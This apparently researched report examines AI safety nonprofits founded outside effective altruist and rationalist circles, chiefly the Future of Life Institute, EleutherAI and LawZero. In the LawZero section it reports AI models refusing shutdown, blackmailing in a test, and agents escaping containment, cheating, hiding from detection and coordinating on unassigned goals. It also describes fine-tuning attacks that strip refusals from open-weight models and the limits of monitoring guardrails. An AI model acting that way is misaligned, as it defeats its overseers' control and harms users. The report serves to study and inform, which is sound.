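# AI safety nonprofits founded outside effective altruist and rationalist networks

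## What makes an AI safety nonprofit independent of effective altruism and rationalism at its founding?

AI safety is research, policy work and campaigning to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Companies, universities and governments do some of this work, and so do nonprofits, which test AI models, publish research, train newcomers and lobby legislators. Many of the best-known nonprofits came out of two overlapping social circles, effective altruism and the rationalist community, but others did so only in part or not at all.

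"AI safety" has a broad and a narrow meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broad one, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on biased software. They also show that many researchers reserve the term for work on catastrophes from future systems. Effective altruists and rationalists mostly use this narrow meaning.

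Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who urged people to give a fixed share of their income to charities backed by good evidence. The early causes were mostly global poverty and the treatment of animals. Some members then adopted longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations matters enormously. They concluded that preventing human extinction is among the best things anyone can do, which led them to work on AI.

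The rationalist community grew around LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and decision-making, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded MIRI and wrote many of the forum's founding essays. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports survey figures showing that 56.5% of LessWrong's users work in computing and 63.9% favour consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and users vote posts up or down. The forum's public, dated archive can help establish who belonged to the community and when.

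The EA-lineage core consists of organisations whose founders came from effective altruist and rationalist networks. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins started MIRI in 2000 under another name, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, followed in 2005. The main early funders were the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and much larger sums followed. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Redwood Research, which does technical safety research, and METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, came later. People moved freely between these organisations. AI Watch, a database of who has worked where, lists the researcher Paul Christiano at ten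 organisations, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and Redwood.

### The claim that effective altruism is foundational

The most developed scholarly account of this core is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. They write that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) are "foundational to this new field". They argue that the communities around these ideas have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

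They support this by looking at four sites where the community does its work:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting, where people estimate when powerful systems will arrive and how likely disaster is
- AI safety research
- prize competitions, which offer money for answers to the community's questions

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these feed one another. They open with an imagined student who reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a campus club, finds the forums, chooses a career based on discussions there, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers on the same forums after work. No one has to formally recruit the student. Once enough such people hold jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, they bring the community's ideas into those institutions.

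The journal version appeared in April 2024 in the online journal First Monday (volume 29, number 4), as part of the special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. Ahmed described some of the study's method in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The research team started in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived grant-maker of the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, and asking who was doing AI safety work. It also looked early on at 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. Ahmed mentions interviews too, but it is not clear how many were used for this paper, because a seminar notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, describes a second project by the same team on the daily practice of people who work on alignment (getting AI systems to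 pursue the aims people intend).

Ahmed and her colleagues began with the grantees of an effective altruist donor and then went to an effective altruist careers site, so they were bound to find effective altruists. They also say that they leave out parallel communities, in particular the researchers and activists who work on AI's present harms. This is a reasonable way to study a culture, but it would probably have missed any safety organisation with no connection to that culture. Four sites also can't show how many organisations are inside or outside it.

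The review process was also unusual. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the contributors reviewed each other's work. Metcalf defended this by saying that reviewers elsewhere had objected to papers for naming power or sounding negative about a community, even though the papers rested on historical and sociological evidence. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) themselves argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications will print. The paper by Ahmed and her colleagues therefore had sympathetic readers before publication and probably few hostile ones, though this doesn't show that it is wrong.

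People with very different loyalties agree, at least, that the AI safety field has roots in effective altruism and rationalism. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and says effective altruism "heavily influenced" its course. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay on the movement's own forum, says effective altruism and rationalism "popularized" AI safety. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these circles and is now one of their fiercest critics, told Hendrix that the field emerged directly from them.

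These claims are not equally strong. Saying that the two networks popularised the subject is a weaker claim than saying they originated it, and worries about uncontrollable machines are older than either movement. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the mathematician Norbert Wiener's article on the moral consequences of automation (1960) and I. J. Good's paper on machines that improve themselves (written in 1965). It also lists a 2004 book by the legal scholar Richard Posner, whose treatment of the subject MIRI itself judged apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The two networks mostly added institutions: forums, salaries, careers advice and a supply of donors.

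"Foundational" could mean that effective altruists and rationalists built the field's first organisations, or that nobody starts a safety organisation without them. The first claim is hard to dispute for the narrow kind of AI safety, and no organisation founded in the 2020s could refute it. Counterexamples bear on the second claim, and how much they prove depends on what exactly the founders did without.

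### Four ties that come apart

A nonprofit can be connected to effective altruist and rationalist networks through its founders' past, its initial funding, its staff or its ideas. Inferring one connection from another is unreliable, but people often do it, for example by assuming that a nonprofit belongs to these networks because it accepted a grant from them.

Funding from an effective altruist source is weak evidence that a nonprofit was founded within the movement. Ahmed told Hendrix that some recipients of FTX Future Fund grants were computer science professors who used the money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching. He said they thought of it as a grant from somewhere and did not look into the project behind it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 with the backing of Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. The grant is a real tie,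 but it cannot explain the founding, which came more than a year earlier.

How staff describe themselves can be just as misleading. Ahmed describes meeting people who wore effective altruist merchandise but said they did not really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. Not everyone she interviewed called themselves an effective altruist or believed in longtermism. The director of an organisation with a dozen such employees could truthfully say that few of the staff were effective altruists.

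Ideas are the hardest criterion to use, because they spread without any contact between people. Anyone can read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example. If agreeing with Bostrom that advanced AI might cause human extinction were enough to make an organisation part of the core, almost no group working on catastrophic risk would count as independent. If the test were instead whether the idea originated with Bostrom or Yudkowsky, one would have to decide how much they drew on I. J. Good.

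The founders' past is a better basis for sorting, mainly for practical reasons. Founders are few, organisations usually name them, and their careers up to the founding date are fixed. Funding changes over time, and Coefficient Giving supports so much of the field that a rule based on funding would move organisations into the core whenever they received a grant from it. Such a rule would end up measuring the funder's reach. Staff lists also change, and old ones are hard to recover. The founders' past also bears most directly on the second claim above, since it shows whether people without a place in the networks could start an organisation.

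This rule can misclassify nonprofits in both directions. A professor with no prior connection might found an institute on an effective altruist grant and hire half the staff through LessWrong, and the institute would still count as founded outside the networks. If Torres started a safety nonprofit, it would count as tied to the movement because of Torres's ten years inside it, although Torres is very unlikely to take instructions from the movement. The report should therefore list each nonprofit's first funding, staff and ideas next to the verdict on its founders, wherever records exist.

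The categories are these:

- An organisation is outside-founded if none of its founders had a documented role in either network before it began, whoever funded it later.
- It is of mixed origin if some founders came from the networks and some did not, or if the founders' ties were slight or disputed.
- It belongs to the EA-lineage core if its founders came from the networks.

A role means something like holding a job or board seat at one of the networks' organisations, running a local group, writing regularly on the forums, or providing substantial funding for the work. Having read the books or given one conference talk does not count. A few forum posts or one small grant count as a slight tie, which puts a nonprofit in the mixed-origin group rather than the core group.

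Taken literally, the rule would wrongly class the oldest organizations as independent. MIRI was founded in 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, before LessWrong or effective altruism existed, so their founders could not have had a role in either at the time. Both still count as core organizations because the networks grew up around them.

### What counts as evidence

A founder's own account is the best evidence of their motives, but it is weaker evidence of whether they belonged to effective altruist or rationalist networks. Before November 2022, closeness to effective altruism could help an applicant get grants. That month Sam Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed, which ended the Future Fund, and many people have since had reason to play down their ties to the movement. Where a founder's description and job history disagree, the job history should usually take precedence.

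Founders' earlier jobs are easier to check, though the records are incomplete. AI Watch lists about 9,000 positions. Roughly one in eight has no start date, which makes it hard to apply a rule based on what a founder did before a given year. About two-thirds have no end date, presumably in some cases because the person still holds the job. There are also fewer entries after 2023, when many newer organisations were starting.

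Forum histories are public and dated, but people can write under pseudonyms, and many regulars read for years without posting. Grant databases list amounts and dates, but they record only the funder's view of the applicant, so the applicant's view of the funder has to be inferred. They may also omit private donations.

A founder may have had ties to effective altruism or rationalism that do not appear in any record. The main databases and forums are in English and lean towards Britain and the United States, so someone who ran a small reading group in Warsaw or Seoul might not appear in them. "Outside-founded" therefore means only that no tie has been found, and a single old post or payslip could change the classification. Researchers are more likely to miss a real connection than to document one that never existed, so any list of independent organisations is probably somewhat too long.

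### A hard case: the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in the Boston area in 2014, works on large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Outside the field, it is best known for its March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Whether it was independent of effective altruism and rationalism at its founding depends on which of its early ties one considers.

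The institute looks like part of the core if judged by its ideas. It focused on existential risk from the start, in much the terms that Bostrom had set out, and its conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought people from the core together with mainstream AI researchers. Its methods later diverged, since most of the core did not work through public appeals to halt development. Ahmed, speaking on Overthink in 2024, described those who want to stop AI development altogether as not particularly well funded. The institute had more money than almost anyone else in the field, though its letter asked only for a temporary pause.

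The staff tie hardly yields an answer. Volunteers ran the institute at first, so there was no payroll to examine.

The institute's first large gift came from Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in January 2015 for a programme of research grants. Musk held no position in either movement, though he had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* a few months earlier. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, and roughly $1.2 million of the programme's money came from Open Philanthropy. Most of the recipients were academics, but the largest award, $1.5 million, went to a research centre under Bostrom, and MIRI received a smaller one. Outside money was therefore funding organisations at the core of the networks, whereas the usual suspicion is that the core funds groups that appear to be outside it. Musk's gift made the institute important, but because he meant it for researchers,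 it is poor evidence about who covered the running costs.

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute a huge holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him the coins unasked. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million, although nobody can sell that much of a thinly traded coin at the quoted price. The gift became its endowment. It came seven years too late to count as first money, and would be hard to classify even if it did, because Buterin was not a career effective altruist but had already given to MIRI. The endowment meant that the institute did not need grants from Coefficient Giving, so it is now financially more independent than many organisations whose founders had fewer ties to effective altruism and rationalism.

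That leaves the institute's five founders. Max Tegmark of MIT and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, are cosmologists who had previously set up a foundation for physics research. Meia Chita-Tegmark was a graduate student in psychology. Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, announced the new institute on LessWrong, which suggests some familiarity with the site but on its own is weak evidence of rationalist ties. The fifth, Jaan Tallinn, had been one of the main funders of the early AI safety field for years before 2014.

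Under the sorting rule, this makes the Future of Life Institute a case of mixed origin, mainly because of Tallinn. His money had helped to keep the core's first organisations going, so it would be odd to say he had no role in the core. If he were left out because a donor is not a member, the classification would depend on how strong Krakovna's connection to LessWrong was.

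## How did EleutherAI grow from a chat server into a safety research institute?

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research institute that builds, releases and studies language models, the systems behind chatbots. It started in July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on Discord, a chat platform, for people who wanted to make a public copy of GPT-3. OpenAI had described the model a few weeks earlier but kept it on its own computers. EleutherAI began with no payroll and no donor, unlike the Future of Life Institute, which had a wealthy donor among its founders. It became a legal entity in 2023.

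### Borrowed machines, 2020 to 2022

Training a large language model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, which hobbyists normally can't afford. Leahy still had free access to such chips through a Google programme for researchers, which he had used as a student in 2019 to try to copy GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) traces the project to an exchange on somebody else's Discord server, where one member suggested training something much bigger and another answered, "this but unironically". They didn't expect to get far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

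They also needed text to train on. OpenAI had not released the text behind GPT-3, and the group considered the raw web pages that anyone could download low in quality. Volunteers spent months assembling the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text, and published a paper on it on 1 January 2021.

The next day the group announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, which promised enough graphics chips to train a model as large as GPT-3. In return, the volunteers would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a compressed version that was cheaper to run, and publish the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, also called parameters) for anyone to use. Neither side paid the other. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who had joined the server a few months earlier, told members that CoreWeave liked open source and wanted to break the monopoly of Microsoft, which then held an exclusive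 licence to GPT-3.

EleutherAI trained its first models, the 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameter versions of GPT-Neo, as a practice run and left the files in storage for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. Its members were surprised that anybody cared. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June. Ben Wang and others trained it on spare Google chips while a global shortage delayed CoreWeave's hardware, and it performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. GPT-NeoX-20B came out in early 2022 and was for a time the largest open-source language model, according to EleutherAI. It had about a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and the group never trained the full-size copy of GPT-3 it had set out to make.

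EleutherAI's first support was therefore computing time from two companies outside the effective altruist and rationalist networks. Leahy at some point applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grant-maker. Its managers declined because EleutherAI seemed to them to be working on making AI more capable, though they offered to consider alignment research by some of the same people. Grant databases tend to omit donated computing time, so a researcher who relied on them would think EleutherAI had no support for two years.

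### Salaries, donors and one large grant

Volunteer labour became scarcer once the lockdowns ended. Leahy later compared running the group to herding cats, because volunteers wanted to do the interesting parts and often left dull jobs, such as fixing bugs and collecting data, undone. Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, got in touch in late 2021 and gave money to keep the project going. Leahy and Black left in 2022 to run Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company. Other members left to start CarperAI, a lab for training models on human preferences, and MedARC, which works on medical AI.

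In early 2023 those who remained incorporated as a nonprofit institute, with Biderman as executive director. Curtis Huebner led alignment research and Shivanshu Purohit led engineering, while Leahy stayed on as a board member alongside Colin Raffel, a computer scientist then at the University of North Carolina. EleutherAI said in its announcement that it made the change because most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job. It added that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time, though not necessarily all as its employees. Its website now lists 15 full- and part-time staff, along with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators.

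EleutherAI's donors in 2023 came mainly from the AI business. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Stability AI, which makes image generators; the model-sharing site Hugging Face; the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda; the design-software company Canva; and Friedman. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement for a US Senate forum on AI, Biderman said that EleutherAI also shared a grant of time on the US government's largest supercomputer with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes training data. She called it the only major grant on that machine for research to advance AI.

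Money from the core's main funder arrived in November 2023, more than three years after EleutherAI's founding. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to study interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and hire people to help her. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) put EleutherAI's annual budget at under $3 million. Spread evenly, the grant came to about $660,000 a year, which is at least 22% of that budget and probably not much more.

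The share is hard to calculate more exactly. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile by a company that sells bookkeeping to charities, gives undated figures of $2.8 million for revenue and $845,000 for assets. On that revenue the share would be 24%. But American charities often have to record a multi-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it, so the same grant could make up most of that year's revenue. The institute's tax returns for 2023 and 2024 would be better evidence than the profile.

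The grant pays for a research team, not the whole institute. It supports Belrose, who has argued publicly that advanced AI will be fairly easy to control, so the funder doesn't seem to be paying for agreement. The Chronicle lists Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, as another backer, along with Hugging Face and Stability AI. It also reports that Biderman, who has had trouble convincing foundations that EleutherAI would stay a nonprofit, turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if it gave up that status.

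### What the safety research consists of

By 2023 other organisations were releasing large models, so EleutherAI no longer had to build its own just to have something to study. It turned to understanding how models learn, mainly using Pythia, which Biderman and colleagues described in a 2023 paper of that name.

Pythia is a set of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has one version trained on the Pile and one trained on a copy of the Pile with duplicate documents removed. Within each version, all the models trained on the same text in the same order, and the researchers saved 154 snapshots of each model during training. Most companies publish at most the finished model, so outsiders can see what it does but not when or why it began to do it. With Pythia, a researcher can go back to a snapshot, find the exact text the model trained on next, and see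 what changed.

Biderman and her colleagues used this to test whether a model is more likely to memorise passages it reads late in training. The position of a passage made little difference, so putting private text early would do little to protect it. In another experiment, they repeated the last stretch of training from an earlier snapshot with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced the models' gender bias on standard tests. These are modest results about small models, and some may not hold for the far larger systems that companies now sell. The method matters more than the findings because it lets researchers test causal claims that they could otherwise only guess at.

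The institute's more direct safety work deals with a weakness of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A company can train a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but once the weights are public, a user can undo this with further training, often in a few dozen steps. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tried to prevent a model from learning the material in the first place, rather than training it to refuse.

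The researchers used a list of technical terms to find training documents that might bear on biological threats, then used a small language model to select which of those to remove. This filtering took under 1% of the computing used for training. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on subjects close to bioweapons. The models trained on filtered text scored near chance on these questions and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

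Then the researchers attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of training on text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, withstood less than a tenth as much.

This is the strongest evidence so far that someone can publish a model's weights without publishing everything dangerous the model might have learned. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when researchers included it in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might recover much of what the filter removed. The tests also measured knowledge only as a proxy for the ability to make a weapon. At 6.9 billion parameters, the models were small, and a more capable one might infer the missing facts from related subjects.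 Filtering probably suits biology, where danger depends on particular knowledge, better than it suits deception, which a model could learn from ordinary novels.

EleutherAI has kept working on these problems. On its website it describes safeguards meant to survive retraining and other attacks by people who hold the weights, as well as studies of deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and models' ability to detect that they are being tested. Although some people in the core regarded EleutherAI as reckless, it now runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. The programme works on making open models safer during their main training. FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave used to help manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which had turned EleutherAI down.

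### Was releasing the models itself unsafe?

Much of the distrust came from people who thought that EleutherAI's models did more harm than its safety research could make up for. They worried mainly that publishing large models, the data behind them and working code helps everyone who wants to build stronger systems, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. Release is also irreversible, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. And one group can release a dangerous model even if every other group able to do so decides against it. That group will tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger, a problem Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse.

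EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defends release with three arguments. First, some important safety research needs direct access to a large model, and most researchers can't afford to train one. Second, almost all the harm from GPT-3 (more than 99%, by the group's estimate) happened when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple the method was. Third, withholding models does not protect public debate from machine-written propaganda, because propagandists already have cheaper options such as troll farms. EleutherAI compares language models to Photoshop and argues that banning the software was never the answer to faked pictures.

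The research argument has held up best. Leahy noted that David Bau's laboratory had used GPT-J to study how a model stores facts, and said that Redwood Research had used GPT-Neo. Redwood belongs to the core, so even an organisation close to the critics found the models useful. In a LessWrong thread, *How harmful are improvements in AI poll*, a member of EleutherAI said the best outcome would be alignment techniques that still work on superhuman systems. The other person in the exchange accepted that open models contribute to safety research.

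The argument that the harm was already done is weaker. EleutherAI listed several companies and institutes that had built comparable models, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, and concluded that if volunteers on donated machines could do it, almost anyone could. But the volunteers had Google's chips and a promise of more from CoreWeave, and a spammer has neither. EleutherAI's answer was that the most dangerous 1% of actors are likely to cause more than 99% of the damage. If those actors can afford to train their own models, release gives them nothing and helps only researchers who are short of money. Most of the argument depends on this claim, which may be right, but the group offered no evidence for it.

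EleutherAI said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times the size of GPT-3, because no one could know what such a system might do. Leahy said in 2022 that the group had also kept at least two discoveries secret for a time, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. He acknowledged that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he didn't think it was.

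An interviewer who had questioned Leahy at length tried to estimate EleutherAI's net effect, using the harm of the GPT-3 paper as his unit. His total ranged from one unit of harm to about three and a quarter units of benefit. He admitted that adding up ranges this way is not how probability works, and the figures are guesses by someone who had come to sympathise with the group. He scored the Pile and future releases as harmful, and GPT-J as more likely harmful than helpful. The only clear benefits he counted were that engineers began to take alignment seriously and core members changed careers to work on it. If his figures are right, EleutherAI did good mostly as a community, and its official defence, which is about the models, fails.

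The worst fears about the models EleutherAI released now look exaggerated. The models were small, companies soon published much better ones, and no catastrophe followed. More careful critics worried that the group would make it more normal to publish weights, and it is harder to say whether it did. Leahy had heard a version of their argument before EleutherAI existed.

### The founders' ties before July 2020

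In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Leahy trained a copy on Google's chips and announced that he would release it on 1 July. He defended the plan in a long essay that linked to several LessWrong posts, including a promise to "say 'oops'", a phrase Yudkowsky had made a motto there, if readers changed his mind as he asked them to. He talked with OpenAI staff for an hour but was not convinced. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI and later co-founded Redwood Research. Shlegeris persuaded him that, whatever the risks of GPT-2 itself, somebody would someday build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers would need a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns.

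Leahy decided not to release the model, largely as a gesture of good faith. It was a poor copy, as he admitted in *Addendum*, a note published with his decision. It scored 43.79 on one standard test, where lower is better, against 18.67 for OpenAI's version, and he had let his training and test data mix. A year later he was helping to copy GPT-3 for release, but none of EleutherAI's three published arguments for release really addresses the argument that had led him to withhold his own model in 2019.

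One founder was reading LessWrong and thinking about safety at least a year before EleutherAI began. But he was hardly an insider, and wrote at the time that he could not have imagined anyone from MIRI wanting to talk to him. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038* introduces him as a researcher whose greatest interests included alignment and whose day job was at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

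There is much less evidence about the other two, Gao and Black. The group's first publication on alignment appeared on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, but not until 2021. The first-year history includes jokes about functional decision theory, which came out of MIRI, and an early greeting to Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist well known on LessWrong. These details show that rationalist culture was familiar on the server within a year, but not that Gao or Black belonged to the community beforehand, and no record that they did has come to light.

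The group's accounts of its motives also differ. In a 2021 history, it said that safety research "was always a primary motivation" but also called the project a hobby for "a few bored nerds". Biderman told the Senate forum that the founders objected to OpenAI keeping GPT-3 from researchers who wanted to study its limits and biases. *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's paper about itself, also puts public access first, in the hope that open models would keep dangers from being hidden. Different members may have had different motives. The events of 2019 make it believable that safety motivated Leahy, but the claim that it motivated the group as a whole may partly reflect hindsight.

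The 2022 paper describes early members as mainly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields outside machine learning. Purohit, who later became head of engineering, wrote that EleutherAI got him to focus on AI safety for the first time. Leahy said he had wanted a place where machine learning researchers would feel at home and alignment would still carry prestige. By his count, five core members changed jobs because of EleutherAI, and four of them went into alignment. Ahmed and her colleagues described how the core's ideas spread without formal recruitment, and EleutherAI fits that description fairly well, even though its money and most of its people came from outside.

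Under the sorting rule, EleutherAI barely qualifies as mixed in origin. None of its founders is known to have had a role in either network before July 2020. But Leahy had done more than read LessWrong. A MIRI employee had changed what he did in a public dispute about AI safety, which is about as strong a tie as a few forum posts would be. Someone who gave the episode less weight could reasonably call EleutherAI outside-founded. Several LessWrong comments by Leahy or Gao from before July 2020 would make the mixed label secure.

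## Which safety organisations did established academics found, and who paid for them?

Unlike EleutherAI's volunteers, established academics can draw on salaries, students and reputations when they start a safety organisation. The most ambitious of their organisations so far is LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montréal that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for research that underlies today's AI. He had already founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where LawZero began. He also founded Element AI, a start-up that the software company ServiceNow bought for $230 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

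### Why Bengio started LawZero

Bengio came to AI safety late, after working for most of his career on making AI more intelligent and applying it to medicine, climate change and education. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier. He credits ChatGPT with changing his mind, and in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and a separate statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

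Bengio's case for a new laboratory is partly technical. Companies first train their models to imitate human writing and then to achieve goals. Humans deceive each other and protect themselves, so Bengio thinks it is crazy to use them as the template for machines that may become smarter than they are. When he launched LawZero, the evidence that models behave this way came mostly from staged tests. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* mentions an OpenAI model that refused instructions to shut down and an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail in a test scenario.

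By September 2026 Bengio could point to real incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had given them. These incidents make his diagnosis more believable, but they don't show whether his remedy works.

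Bengio also made an institutional case, writing in his launch post that he wanted "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives". LawZero has said that being a nonprofit keeps it "insulated from market and government pressures". BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, quoted that phrase in a report that two governments were about to become LawZero's largest backers.

Bengio is not known to have held a job or board seat at an effective altruist or rationalist organisation before LawZero. Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist movement's main funder, gave his laboratory, Mila, $2.4 million in 2017 for safety research by Bengio and several colleagues, and helped to pay for LawZero eight years later. The 2017 grant did not give him a role in the networks, so LawZero is outside-founded, though someone who counted the grant as a slight tie would call it mixed.

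### How Scientist AI is meant to work

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system that would only answer questions, and would answer them with probabilities. Most large developers are now building agents instead, which pursue a goal through a series of actions. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, reports that Scientist AI will have neither a memory nor goals. The system is modelled on a scientist who tries to understand the world without wanting it to turn out one way or another.

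Bengio and colleagues set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), published a few months before the launch. The design has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Scientist AI is supposed to treat human writing as evidence that needs explaining. If thousands of web pages claim that a drug is harmless, a chatbot may learn to repeat the claim, but Scientist AI should consider possible reasons people wrote those pages, such as payment from the manufacturer.

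The first practical use would be as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the proposed action causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The estimate is an average over theories, with each theory weighted by how well the data support it:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

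Suppose an agent is about to install a software update, and two theories fit the evidence. There is a 90% probability that the update is sound, with a 0.1% chance of harm, and a 10% probability that someone has tampered with it, with a 50% chance of harm. The weighted average is about 5.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the installation. A system that used only the more likely theory would put the risk at 0.1% and allow it. This is why Bengio cares so much about getting AI systems to represent their own uncertainty.

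Bengio and other colleagues had worked on a more cautious version in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Averaging can still understate the danger if the true theory has a low probability. Their guardrail instead uses the estimate from the most alarming theory that remains plausible given the data. In the example above, it would put the risk at 50%. They proved that such an estimate is very unlikely to fall below the true risk under certain assumptions, mainly that the true theory is among those the system considers and did not start out with too small a probability. They also tried the idea on a toy problem in which an agent chooses between slot machines that may explode.

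The 2025 paper argues for a system that did not yet exist, and the 2024 paper proves results under conditions that current AI systems don't meet. Nobody can list every theory of how the world works, and a real neural network can only approximate the probabilities in the formula. An approximation might be good enough, but the proof doesn't cover it. The two papers make a good case that a guardrail with accurate probabilities would be useful, but they give much less reason to think that LawZero can build one that is accurate about situations nobody has seen before, where accuracy matters most.

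When Germany agreed to fund LawZero, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the planned system "inherently safe" and said it works purely on the basis of facts. His ministry was more cautious the same week, playing down hopes of simple solutions to the dangers of AI, according to *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026), a report from the Berlin broadcaster rbb.

Even an accurate guardrail would leave several problems:

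- Bengio accepts that it must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, so LawZero has to keep up with companies that spend vastly more. It plans to start from open-source models, which saves money. But those models learned by imitating people, which is the habit he wants to get away from.
- Small risks add up. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once, yet a limit of 1% per action would let every one of them through. A much stricter limit would block a lot of useful work, and customers might then switch the guardrail off.
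- A system without goals can serve somebody else's. A user could ask which of a thousand plans is most likely to achieve some aim, carry out the best one, and ask again. That turns a predictor into an agent with very little extra work.

The last of these is probably the hardest to fix by design, since the system exists to predict what an action will do. The fix has to depend partly on who gets access. Bengio seems to accept this, because he argues for government regulation alongside the technical work.

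### Thirty million dollars, then up to three hundred

LawZero started with about US$30 million and 15 staff. Campus Technology lists Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute as donors. Only Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has no particular tie to effective altruism. Neither Campus Technology nor SiliconANGLE gives each donor's share, so the other three could have given anything from a small fraction to nearly all of the initial funding.

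Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives the launch funding as $40 million without naming a currency. That figure is almost certainly the same sum in Canadian dollars.

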